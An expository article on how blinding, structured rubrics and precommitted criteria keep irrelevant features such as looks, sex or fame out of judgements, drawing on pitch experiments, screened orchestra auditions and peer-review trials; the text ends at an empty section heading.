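# Blinding, Structured Rubrics and Precommitted Criteria as Safeguards in Evaluation

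## How irrelevant features enter a judgement, and three ways to keep them out

Blinding, structured rubrics and precommitted criteria are ways to keep irrelevant features out of an evaluation. An evaluator is whoever gives the judgement, such as a juror, a peer reviewer, an interviewer, or an AI model that scores the outputs of other models. An irrelevant feature is one that the evaluator, or the people the evaluator acts for, would not on reflection want to count, such as a job applicant's looks. Blinding hides the feature from the evaluator. A rubric is a written list of criteria, with scales or weights, for scoring each option. Without one, evaluators usually give a holistic judgement, which is a single overall rating. Precommitment means fixing criteria, weights or analyses before seeing the options or results they will apply to.

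Business pitches show the problem clearly because a researcher can keep the pitch constant and change the presenter. *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (Brooks, Huang and colleagues, 2014) started with 90 recorded pitches from three American competitions, where panels of angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) had awarded start-up funding. The presenters were 70 men and 20 women, and 30 of the 90 won. Sixty other investors, who did not know the results, rated each presenter's looks. Men's odds of winning were 1.57 times women's. Better-looking men won more often than other men, but looks made no significant difference among the women.

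In real competitions, attractive men may simply have had better ventures, so the researchers ran two experiments. In one, 521 people online watched videos for two veterinary-technology companies, which had slides and a voice-over but showed no presenter. The researchers randomly gave one video a male voice and the other a female voice, without changing either script. About 68% of participants chose to fund the company with the male voice, although they earned more for picking the venture that a panel of experts rated higher. In the other experiment, 194 people in a laboratory watched one pitch next to a photograph of its supposed presenter and rated how likely they were to invest, from 1 to 7. (A figure caption gives 520 participants, but the reported statistics fit 194.) The attractive man averaged 5.21 and the unattractive man 4.59. The two women averaged 4.14 and 4.35, a difference that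 could be due to chance. Looks had no significant effect when men and women were combined, so the finding is about men, and it rests on fairly small groups and one industry.

### Halo and shifting criteria

Laboratory participants also rated the pitch as more "logical" with a male voice than with a female one (5.87 against 5.32) and more "fact based" (5.51 against 4.81), though the words were identical. This resembles the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person changes ratings of particular attributes.

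Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested whether liking a person affects ratings of their other traits. They showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who acted warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The difference almost disappeared among a further 34 students who watched the tapes without sound, so it was not simply that he looked better when he was being friendly. Most students denied that their liking had affected the other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment closer to the grading of work, in which Landy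 and Sigall (1974) found that male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor.

It takes an experiment to show that a person's pleasantness influences ratings of their looks. A correlation between the two ratings could reflect accurate perception, since pleasant people might really be better looking on average. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review of the research on ratings, proposes a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because true and illusory halo are so hard to separate.

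An irrelevant feature can also bias a judgement without distorting any single rating, by changing which criteria the evaluator treats as important. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, cite an experiment in which participants choosing a police chief stressed either street experience or education, depending on which the male candidate had.

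### A model of the score

A simple model covers both routes:

score = quality + weight × irrelevant feature + noise

Quality is what the score should measure. The feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the weight is the number of points the evaluator adds for it, knowingly or not. Noise is random error.

Suppose plan A has a quality of 70 and plan B has a quality of 64, but only B's presenter is attractive, and the evaluator adds 10 points for looks. Without random error, B wins 74 to 70 when the presenters are visible, and A wins 70 to 64 when they are hidden. If each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, A wins about 29% of the time when the presenters are visible and about 80% of the time when they are hidden. Blinding removes the bias from looks but not the random error, so the evaluator still picks the worse plan about 20% of the time.

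Now suppose the feature is a founder's record of past success, and that plans from founders with a record average 70 in quality while other founders' plans average 60. Within each group, quality varies with a standard deviation of 5, and so does the evaluator's error. The evaluator reads plan C, from a founder with a record, as a 62, and plan D, from a founder without one, as a 66. A blind evaluator picks D. Because quality and error vary equally, the best estimate for each plan is halfway between its reading and its group's average, which gives 66 for C and 63 for D. The blind evaluator has therefore picked the plan that is probably worse. The 10-point weight, which was a mistake for looks, is exactly right for the record. Over many such pairs, the blind and informed evaluators disagree about one time in seven, and when they do, the blind evaluator's pick is worse by about 3 points on average.

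In *No Peeking*, a defence of blind peer review, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) consider a similar case in which 95% of an author's past papers are good and a reviewer is less reliable than that at telling good papers from bad. The reviewer would then do better to trust the record. They doubt that reviewers can do this in practice, because the public record leaves out rejected papers and researchers change their topics, their teams and how hard they work.

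### Good's theorem, and when blinding can help

The loss in the second example is an instance of a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson's own paper of 1931. The agent chooses among acts Aⱼ, is unsure which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and gets utility uᵢⱼ from act Aⱼ if Hᵢ holds. An observation would produce one of the findings Eₖ. The expected utilities are:

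- choosing now: maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- looking first: Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

An agent who looks at the evidence before choosing can pick a different act for each finding. The agent can also pick the same act whatever the finding, which has the same expected value as choosing without looking. Looking therefore cannot lower the expected value, and raises it whenever some finding would change the choice.

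Blinding, then, never improves an ideal reasoner's accuracy. An ideal reasoner who saw plan B's presenter would give the presenter's looks no weight. Any case for blinding must rest on how real evaluations differ from the theorem's assumptions or aims.

Evaluators may give a feature the wrong weight. Suppose that founders with a record had plans only 2 points better on average, so the right weight was 2. An evaluator who still added 10 would choose plans about 0.4 points worse, on average, than a blind evaluator would, and the blind evaluator's choices would be only 0.04 points worse than the ideal. Blinding does little harm to the choices when the feature carries little information, but it does more when the gap is 10 points. In that case, even somebody who never read the plans and always backed the founder with a record would do slightly better than the blind evaluator. Evaluators can also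 misweigh evidence by counting it twice. Fath (2020), in *Exploring Preferences for ‘Blinding’ One’s Own Judgment*, gives the example of a teacher who knows a student's multiple-choice score while grading the same student's essay. The score is a valid cue to the essay's quality, but it also affects how the teacher reads an ambiguous sentence, and then it is counted again in the total.

Some evaluators know how much weight a feature deserves but cannot apply it, a problem with its own research literature. Others weigh the information well, but for a purpose other than the organisation's. Good's theorem is about the agent's own utility, and Brooks and colleagues concede that early investors may be rational to avoid women's ventures if they expect discrimination at every later stage of growth. A competition set up to fund the best ideas has a different purpose from those investors.

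Finally, people may want a feature excluded even when it would make a judgement more accurate. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, distinguish rules that exclude evidence because it would mislead from rules that exclude it for policy reasons, whatever the effect on accuracy. The policy rules cover privileged conversations between lawyer and client. Similarly, an employer may refuse to use an informative feature because it is unfair to judge applicants by the average of their group. Excluding a feature may also protect trust in the evaluator. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem does not hold universally and examines the assumptions in its proof. One assumption is that looking has no side effects, but people may lose confidence in an evaluator they know has looked. Ballantyne and Celniker hypothesize that outsiders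 will put more trust in a field that reviews blind.

### Why an instruction to ignore something often fails

Blinding would be unnecessary if evaluators could ignore an irrelevant feature when asked. According to Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994), people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they are aware of it, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Telling a person or an AI model to ignore a feature provides at most the awareness and the motivation.

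People often don't even notice that an irrelevant feature has influenced their judgement. Axt and colleagues had about 6,300 people admit or reject 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society on the basis of grades, a recommendation and an interview score, with a photograph attached. On average, participants held attractive applicants to a more lenient standard. Yet 83% of one sample and 77% of the other said they had treated more and less attractive applicants equally.

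Knowing the size of a bias is even harder. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), report that warning people about a bias sometimes removes it, sometimes leads them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changes nothing. People who have been prompted to think about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that the idea came from an arbitrary source, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would.

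Wistrich and colleagues tested whether sitting judges could disregard information they should not have heard, as the law presumes they can. Settlement demands, privileged conversations and a plaintiff's past convictions influenced the judges' decisions, even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible. The judges did ignore the outcome of a search when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it, and they ignored information that police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. Trying to suppress a thought can also backfire. Wegner's *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009) describes how the mental process that monitors for an unwanted thought makes that thought more likely under stress, time pressure or distraction.

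Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Intentionally Biased* (2019) instead attributes the failure to ignore information mostly to motivation. About 70% of participants thought the information they were supposed to ignore would make their answers more accurate, so they had little reason to disregard it. In a mock murder trial, a judge's instruction to disregard an illegally recorded confession worked poorly on its own, but guilty votes fell once the judge explained the consequences of allowing warrantless searches. This is good evidence that giving reasons helps, at least when the information is a fact people can choose to leave out of an argument. The finding applies less well to looks. In the honour-society task, 94% of one sample and 86% of the other said they wanted to be even-handed, but looks still biased their judgements.

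Axt and colleagues also tried six remedies on that task. Five failed to reduce the tilt: warning people that researchers would check their work, teaching them about confirmation bias, offering a charity donation for accuracy, having them write down their criteria beforehand, and forcing a four-second delay. The sixth, a rehearsed if-then plan to ignore the applicant's face, removed the tilt in one sample and roughly halved it in the other. It probably worked better because it was the closest to not seeing the face at all.

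Across eight studies with 5,350 participants, Fath found that people often chose to see potentially biasing information even while acknowledging that they should not and that it would probably sway them, so in practice somebody else usually has to hide it.

### What each safeguard blocks

Blinding closes both routes by hiding the feature. If evaluators can't see someone's looks, those looks can't affect a rating or lead them to rearrange the criteria. A hidden feature can still affect the judgement if evaluators can guess it from a proxy, meaning another feature they can see. Blinding can also be temporary. An evaluator can score the plan blind, and a colleague can then add a set number of points for the founder's record, which recovers the accuracy lost in the second example.

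Precommitment prevents shifting criteria, since an evaluator who has already fixed the weight of education cannot raise it to suit a favourite, but it does not reduce the halo effect. That may be why writing down criteria failed in the honour-society task, where the relevant information was already presented as grades and scores, leaving little room for shifting. It was also the remedy people trusted most, with 61% to 80% of those Axt and colleagues asked to forecast the results expecting it to work.

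A rubric makes the evaluator consider every criterion, and fixed weights limit how much the evaluator can shift the importance of each one. But irrelevant features can still bias the individual ratings. People rated the same script as more logical when they heard it in a man's voice, even though they were scoring a specific criterion.

### Bias, validity and agreement

Researchers judge these safeguards by several measures, and one can improve while another worsens. Bias is how much the score changes when only the irrelevant feature changes, which is that feature's weight in the model. Validity is how well a score predicts or matches what it should measure, often given as a correlation. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different evaluators' scores of the same items match.

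The honour-society task shows that bias and accuracy can change separately. The forced delay raised the share of correct decisions from 67.5% to 69.4% in one sample and from 66.3% to 69.1% in the other, but did not change the bias towards attractive applicants. The if-then plan reduced that bias and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Agreement between evaluators is easy to misread, because evaluators who share an error also agree with one another. Suppose that half the plans in a pool have attractive presenters, that looks are unrelated to quality, and that every evaluator adds 10 points for an attractive presenter. Suppose also that true quality and each evaluator's independent noise both have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two evaluators' scores then correlate at 0.67, and each evaluator's scores correlate with true quality at 0.58. Hiding the presenters lowers the correlation between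 evaluators to 0.50, so an organisation that tracked only agreement would conclude that blinding had made its evaluators worse, even though their correlation with true quality had risen to 0.71.

Validity is the most important measure for accuracy and the hardest to obtain, because it requires an independent record of quality. In their online experiment, Brooks and colleagues defined the better venture by forecasts that were themselves ratings: twelve experienced investors gave one company 4.40 out of 7 and the other 3.75.

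## Orchestra auditions behind a screen

For much of the twentieth century, the music directors of the major American orchestras largely handpicked new players, mostly from the male students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of these orchestras began to advertise openings widely, put their own players on the audition committee, and hang a screen between the committee and the candidate. The Boston Symphony Orchestra had used a screen since 1952. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), by the economists Goldin and Rouse, used the change to test whether juries had been biased against women, and became one of the most cited studies on gender bias.

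### How a screened audition works

The screen is either a heavy cloth that lets sound through or something like a large room divider. Footsteps can reveal a candidate's sex, so some orchestras roll out a carpet to the centre of the stage. Where there is no carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself. Jurors rate candidates by number, and only the personnel manager knows whose number is whose. Playing style is a poor guide to identity because candidates play set excerpts for only 5 to 10 minutes. Musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who guess who is playing are usually wrong.

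Orchestras use the screen for only part of the hiring process. In Goldin and Rouse's records, it was up in 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semi-finals, but in only 17% of finals, where the music director joins the jury. Fang and O’Flaherty point out in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (2020) that many top orchestras also have two stages with no screen. They review résumés and recordings before the live rounds, and try out the winner in rehearsals and concerts afterwards. For one vacancy at the Metropolitan Opera in 2014, 208 people sent résumés, about 67 played in the preliminary round, 15 reached the semi-final and 2 reached the final.

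### Comparing the same musician with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse collected eight major orchestras' records of auditions held from the late 1950s to 1995. The records cover 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds, or 14,121 person-rounds (one musician playing in one round).

In the simplest comparison, women did worse relative to men with screens. Their hiring rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in auditions with a screen in every round (standard error 1.2) and 0.6 points above men's in all other auditions (standard error 1.0). A standard error shows how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as different from zero. Goldin and Rouse think that screens encouraged less accomplished women to audition, which lowered the women's average, but they admit in a footnote that they could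 not show this from their data.

Their solution was to compare each musician with herself or himself. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of advancing = musician's own level + a × screen + b × (screen and woman) + other factors

Here b is the women's gain from the screen minus the men's. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, the share of women advancing, among those who played under both conditions, rose 9.3 points, from 19.3% without a screen to 28.6% with one. The men's share fell 2.3 points, from 22.5% to 20.2%. The difference between the two changes is 11.6 points, or 11.1 after adjusting for the year, the instrument and other factors.

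| Stage | Women's success, open → screened | Men's success, open → screened | Women's extra gain in points, adjusted (standard error) | Person-rounds behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semi-final | 19.3% → 28.6% | 22.5% → 20.2% | +11.1 (6.7) | 639 |
| Preliminary before a semi-final | 13.3% → 20.0% | 0% → 8.3% | −2.5 (25.1) | 55 |
| Semi-final | 56.8% → 38.5% | 29.5% → 36.8% | −23.5 (13.3) | 223 |
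| Final | 8.7% → 23.5% | 13.3% → 0% | +33.1 (18.1) | 67 |
| Hired, whole audition | 1.7% → 2.7% | 2.7% → 2.6% | +0.6 (1.3) | 911 |

None of the adjusted estimates is twice its standard error. Goldin and Rouse call the gains in the first kind of preliminary round and in the final statistically significant, but that is true only at a looser threshold. The semi-final result, which goes in the opposite direction, passes that threshold too. They suggest it arose because committees wanted more women in the final and could favour them only when they could see them. If so, the screen was still removing a bias, in this case one in women's favour, as happened when Australian public-service managers shortlisted applicants without knowing their sex. However, this explanation is a guess that Goldin and Rouse made after seeing the result.

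Comparing musicians with themselves rules out constant differences between them, such as early training, but not differences that change over time. Screened auditions tended to come later, so if women improved faster than men between auditions, the screen would appear to have helped them. Controlling for the number of earlier auditions and the years since the last one made little difference. The orchestras may also have differed, since the open preliminary rounds in this comparison come from a single orchestra. To check this, Goldin and Rouse compared each of the three orchestras that had changed their policy with itself. Women's extra gain was 4.1 points with a standard error of 3.9, almost the same as without that control.

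The records can't show whether the screen affects who gets the job, which is the most important outcome. Fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, so even a small gain is valuable. Goldin and Rouse give an example with 30 candidates per audition, in which women go from 20% to 30% of candidates and from 10% to 35% of hires, roughly as happened historically. For that to happen, a woman's chance of winning has to rise by 2.2 points, from 1.7% to 3.9%. The screen's estimated effect of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.3, is compatible with that whole increase and also with no effect.

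Goldin and Rouse also used the published rosters of eleven orchestras, which list 1,128 new members between 1970 and 1996. They estimated that the screen raised the chance that a new member was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, equal to 30% of the growth in women's share of new hires, but this estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison would be misleading if orchestras with more women had adopted screens much sooner, but they do not seem to have done so.

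### The "50 per cent" and its critics

In their conclusion, Goldin and Rouse write that the screen raised a woman's probability of advancing from "certain preliminary rounds" by 50%. They don't show the calculation, but the number almost certainly comes from the rise in women's success rate from 19.3% without a screen to 28.6% with one, a 48% increase. Converted back into counts, those rates are 18 successes in 93 attempts and 32 in 112. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +21 percentage points. The claim that the screen made women several times more likely to win a final is based on even less data, with 2 successes in 23 attempts without a screen and 4 in 17 with one.

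The 50 percent figure was in circulation before the paper appeared in a journal. *Orchestrating Impartiality*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's 1997 summary of the working paper, gives it as "about 50 percent" for certain preliminary rounds. The blog post *From the Archives* (Graph Paper Diaries, 2019) notes that the abstract of the 2000 article omits the figure and mentions the large standard errors and the contrary result. Later accounts dropped the qualifications. In 2013 the Guardian reported that a screen in the preliminary round made a woman 50% more likely to reach the finals. Even Hot Air (2019), which quotes that passage to criticise the study, says the study found orchestras were 50% more likely to hire women.

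Graph Paper Diaries had already reported in 2017 that the results were more mixed than popular accounts suggested. The criticism reached a wider audience in 2019, after the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen published the blog post *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. Pallesen pointed out that the simple comparison favours men and that the comparisons of the same musicians use very small samples. One result in the round-by-round table, for finals, had a p-value of 0.042, under the usual 0.05 threshold. Pallesen corrected it for eight tests, which gives about 0.33. The eight tests are really four kinds of round analysed twice, so the correction is somewhat harsh, but correcting for four still gives 0.17. His use of the simple comparison is less persuasive, because that comparison ignores any difference in ability between the women who entered screened auditions and those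 who entered open ones.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, agreed that the data were too noisy for strong conclusions. He wrote that "you shouldn't be running around making a big deal about point estimates" with such large standard errors, as quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*. He also acknowledged that Goldin and Rouse had been fairly clear about the limitations.

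Goldin replied in an interview with the columnist Faye Flam that the 50% figure came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applied only to certain stages (Flam, 2019, *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*). Flam adds that noisy data don't prove that there was no effect or no discrimination. That is right, but it doesn't make the 50% figure reliable. The records weakly support the idea that screens helped women in some rounds, but they can't show by how much.

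### Newer data on orchestras

*Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, using records of 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. It tests whether a jury's bias depends on the instrument, since women hold most of the flute and harp positions in French orchestras but very few of the trombone and tuba positions. The analysis excludes first rounds, where many candidates fall well short of the standard, and any round that followed one without a screen, because a biased jury might already have shaped the pool of candidates. It then uses one randomly chosen performance per musician, for a total of 1,339 performances.

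Players of the rarer sex for their instrument did better than the other sex with a screen and worse without one. According to the model's coefficients, on an instrument with 10% women, a woman's odds of passing a round are about 1.5 times a man's with a screen and about half a man's without one. On an instrument with 75% women, her odds are about half a man's with a screen and about twice a man's without one. At around 40% women, the sexes do equally well with or without a screen. The coefficient for this reversal is 3.60 with a standard error of 1.38, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

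Parodi and colleagues think the rarer sex does better behind the screen because only its best and most determined members continue through training, as with female trombonists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that juries change their choices when they can see the candidates. The study also isn't an experiment, and its findings depend on the assumption that candidates don't choose competitions by whether there is a screen, which is plausible because permanent jobs are so scarce.

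If the French pattern holds elsewhere, it may help explain why Goldin and Rouse's results were so unclear. A screen that helps female trombonists and hurts female flautists could have almost no average effect on women while removing a large bias in auditions for each instrument.

Fang and O'Flaherty looked for a similar effect on Asian musicians, whom they identified by surname in the rosters of eight American orchestras. After adjusting for year and orchestra, they found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian players when they used screens. The researchers had no records of who auditioned, so part of the increase may come from more Asian musicians applying, perhaps because they expected fairer treatment.

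### Seeing a performance and hearing it

A screen hides how musicians move as well as their sex and race, and their movements may also affect how people judge them. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay gave people six-second clips of the top three performers in classical piano competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Guessing would be correct a third of the time. Participants chose correctly 46% of the time with silent video and 28% with sound alone, according to Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023). Professional musicians had similar results, and Medical Xpress (2013) reports that people could also pick winners from silent, moving black-and-white outlines, which suggests that they were responding to movement rather than good looks.

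But Tsay's participants were guessing who had won, not who had played best. The original judges may have been swayed by what they saw, or better players may move more convincingly, and only the first would be a bias. Six seconds of sound also reveals little about finalists who all play superbly. The Conversation similarly objects that people may rely on looks when performers are hard to tell apart but still judge most music by its sound.

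Replications have been mixed. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) reproduced Tsay's result in a large sample, but people did no better than chance with different videos of comparable performances. In another replication, *Sound judgment*, participants choosing between a winner and one other musician beat chance only when they heard the music without seeing it. Tsay's experiments therefore show that seeing a performance can help people identify the winners of some competitions, but not that sight usually outweighs sound.

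### What the jury loses, and whether to drop the screen

Some of what a screen hides is relevant to the job. Fang and O'Flaherty quote Douglas Yeo, a former bass trombonist of the Boston Symphony, who explains that orchestras hold trials to avoid hiring a virtuoso soloist who can't adapt to playing with others. Jobs in top orchestras come with tenure, so a bad choice can last for decades. A trial tests ensemble playing, which a solo audition can't, but it also lets the orchestra see the player. The League of American Orchestras' *Rethinking Blind Auditions* (2021) warns of the same problem in the later live rounds, where most orchestras take the screen down.

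In July 2020 Anthony Tommasini, a New York Times critic, argued that orchestras should give up blind auditions because they prevented deliberate steps towards racial diversity. He said that top candidates are now so good that little distinguishes them, and he wanted orchestras to consider talent for teaching and interest in unusual repertoire as well. Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (2020) quotes him and objects that he is asking orchestras to hire by ethnicity rather than musical quality. Ethics Alarms' *The Classical Music Critic of the New York Times Thinks That Symphony* (2021) replies that an orchestra's only purpose is to sound as good as possible, and that any quality that improves a musician's playing will be audible from behind the screen.

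Much of this disagreement is about whether race is irrelevant to hiring. A screen gives race no weight, so an orchestra that wants it to count in favour of some candidates has to take the screen down at some point. Teaching is easier to accommodate, because a committee could use screened rounds to find the players it considers good enough to hire and then compare their teaching openly.

Near-ties between candidates don't clearly justify dropping the screen either. Choosing between equally good players on other grounds doesn't make the orchestra sound worse, but Parodi and colleagues suggest that juries fall back on stereotypes when candidates are hard to tell apart. A jury that can see the players can favour those who are under-represented, but it can also favour the kind of player it is used to seeing, as the French juries did. Black musicians have asked for screens for that reason. In the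 late 1960s the cellist Earl Madison accused the New York Philharmonic of discrimination, partly because it auditioned players without a screen. According to Goldin and Rouse, the orchestra was cleared of discrimination in filling permanent positions but not in hiring substitutes.

The League of American Orchestras' *Anti-Asian Discrimination in American Orchestras* (2021) reports that the non-white share of musicians rose from 3.4% in 1980 to 14.2% in 2014. These figures don't settle the dispute, because they include Asian players and so can't show how Black and Latino musicians fared. They also don't separate the effect of screens from changes in who trained. *Classical Music*, a book on the profession, traces the absence of Black and Latino players partly to unequal access to teaching and mentoring from an early age. Fang and O'Flaherty estimate that it takes 25 to 30 years to get from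 first lessons to a major orchestra, so children who start now would audition for one in the 2050s.

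## Peer review with authors' names hidden

Journals and conferences choose which research to publish through peer review, in which other researchers read each manuscript and recommend whether to accept it. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's identity. Open review is a looser term for practices such as telling authors who their reviewers were or publishing the reviews. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the American Sociological Review was the first journal to hide authors' names as a rule. In the 1950s it began asking authors to put their names on a detachable cover page. The practice spread through the social sciences and humanities, but most journals in medicine and the natural sciences kept names visible. Funding agencies and observatories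 also use peer review to choose among research proposals.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name matters in peer review. The experiment used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith and Inoua ran the experiment with four colleagues. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations had named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review.

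| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. This looks like the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson found with the Belgian instructor.

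The gap in fame was extreme, since Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Inoua's name may also have suggested a foreign author to some reviewers, so fame may not explain all of its effect. The reviewers who saw Smith's name were not misled, because Smith had co-written the paper. The experiment shows that the name changed reviewers' judgements, but not which group judged the paper correctly.

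In ordinary single-blind review, people often know the author's name before they agree to review. Huber and colleagues tested the effect of this with two further groups. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed were milder than those who found out later, and the difference between their recommendations and blind reviewers' could be due to chance. So showing names from the start clearly helped Smith, but it is less certain that it hurt Inoua.

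### Fame and institution in ordinary submissions

The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, tested blinding by assigning each of the year's 500 submissions to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compares papers that the blind reviewers had rated equally. For reviewers who saw the names, the odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if an author came from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high if one came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds 2.10 times as high would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. The two groups gave similar scores on average, so seeing names mostly changed which papers reviewers favoured.

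These estimates have two weaknesses. First, reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured those from top universities and companies. Some may have bid for a famous author's paper because they already liked that author's work. Second, the measure of quality averages two blind reviewers' scores, which correlated at only 0.38, so almost half of its variation is noise. If famous authors do write better papers, adjusting for this measure leaves part of their real advantage in the estimated effect of fame.

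Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided both problems at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see names or not, then randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw names and two who didn't. On a scale of 1 to 10, submissions presented by non-students averaged 6.26 with names and 5.92 without, while students' submissions averaged 5.73 and 5.74. Blinding therefore lowered non-students' scores and left students' scores almost unchanged. If the conference had used only the non-blind scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable non-students. With only the blind scores, the gap would have been about 1 point.

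The gap between presenters from top-20 institutions and the rest also shrank when reviewers could not see names, from 0.79 to 0.54 points, but that change is less certain. The remaining gap suggests that submissions from the top institutions were, on average, somewhat better or at least closer to what reviewers liked.

An older and more notorious experiment, published by Peters and Ceci in 1982, is harder to interpret. They resubmitted twelve papers to the journals that had published them, using invented authors at invented, obscure institutions. According to Tomkins and colleagues, editors and reviewers recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit papers under the original names for comparison, and peer review is inconsistent enough that some would probably have been rejected anyway. When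 the organisers of a large machine-learning conference, then called NIPS, had two separate committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at the journal Functional Ecology. Between 2019 and 2022, the journal received 3,739 research papers and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. It decided at random which papers would carry a title page with the authors' names. With names visible, papers whose first authors lived in richer countries, or in countries where people speak better English, got higher ratings and more invitations to revise, according to The Bookseller's *British Ecological Society to transition to anonymous peer review*. The British Ecological Society, which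 publishes the journal, decided to adopt anonymous review as a result. Hiding names from reviewers may not be enough, because editors make the final decision. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial and found bias among editors even after adjusting for the reviewers' bias and the papers' quality. They recommend triple-blind review, which also hides the authors' identities from the editor.

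Not every experiment finds much bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, researchers asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. However, the scientists were answering a survey, not deciding what to publish, and a famous person's name may affect reviewers more than a famous university's.

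### Gender

The evidence that hiding names helps women is weaker. At WSDM, papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of a positive single-blind review, a difference that could be due to chance. Blinding had no effect on gender differences at Functional Ecology, and Uchida's estimates for gender were too imprecise to show an effect.

When Tomkins and colleagues combined their result with earlier ones, they found a statistically significant overall disadvantage for women. But several of the earlier studies compared a journal or conference before and after it adopted blinding, so other changes over time could explain their results. The journal Behavioral Ecology, for example, published more papers with female first authors after it went double-blind in 2001, but similar journals that kept names visible saw a comparable rise. In *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*, Cox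 and Montgomerie (2019) found that Behavioral Ecology had no larger a share of female authorships from 2010 to 2018 than four single-blind journals.

A gender gap can also persist when reviewers don't see applicants' names. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied research proposals to the Gates Foundation, which used this kind of review. Among 6,794 applications from researchers in the United States, women were about 16% less likely than men to win funding, according to the World Bank's *Gender bias and getting grants*. Kolev and colleagues found that the gap in scores remained after they adjusted for topic, the reviewer's gender, and the applicant's career length and publications, but was no longer significant once they adjusted for wording. Women used more "narrow" words, which are common in some topics and rare in others, while men used more "broad"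 words, which appear about equally often in every topic.

The wording that predicted higher scores did not predict better research afterwards, so it appears to be an irrelevant feature. Reviewers could favour men without guessing anyone's gender if they preferred a style that men used more often. Wording might partly reflect differences in the proposed research that the topic categories missed, but if style is the cause, hiding names cannot remove its effect, because reviewers have to read the text. Hiding names also cannot stop reviewers from favouring striking results. Journals address that problem with registered reports, which they accept before the results exist.

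### Hubble telescope time

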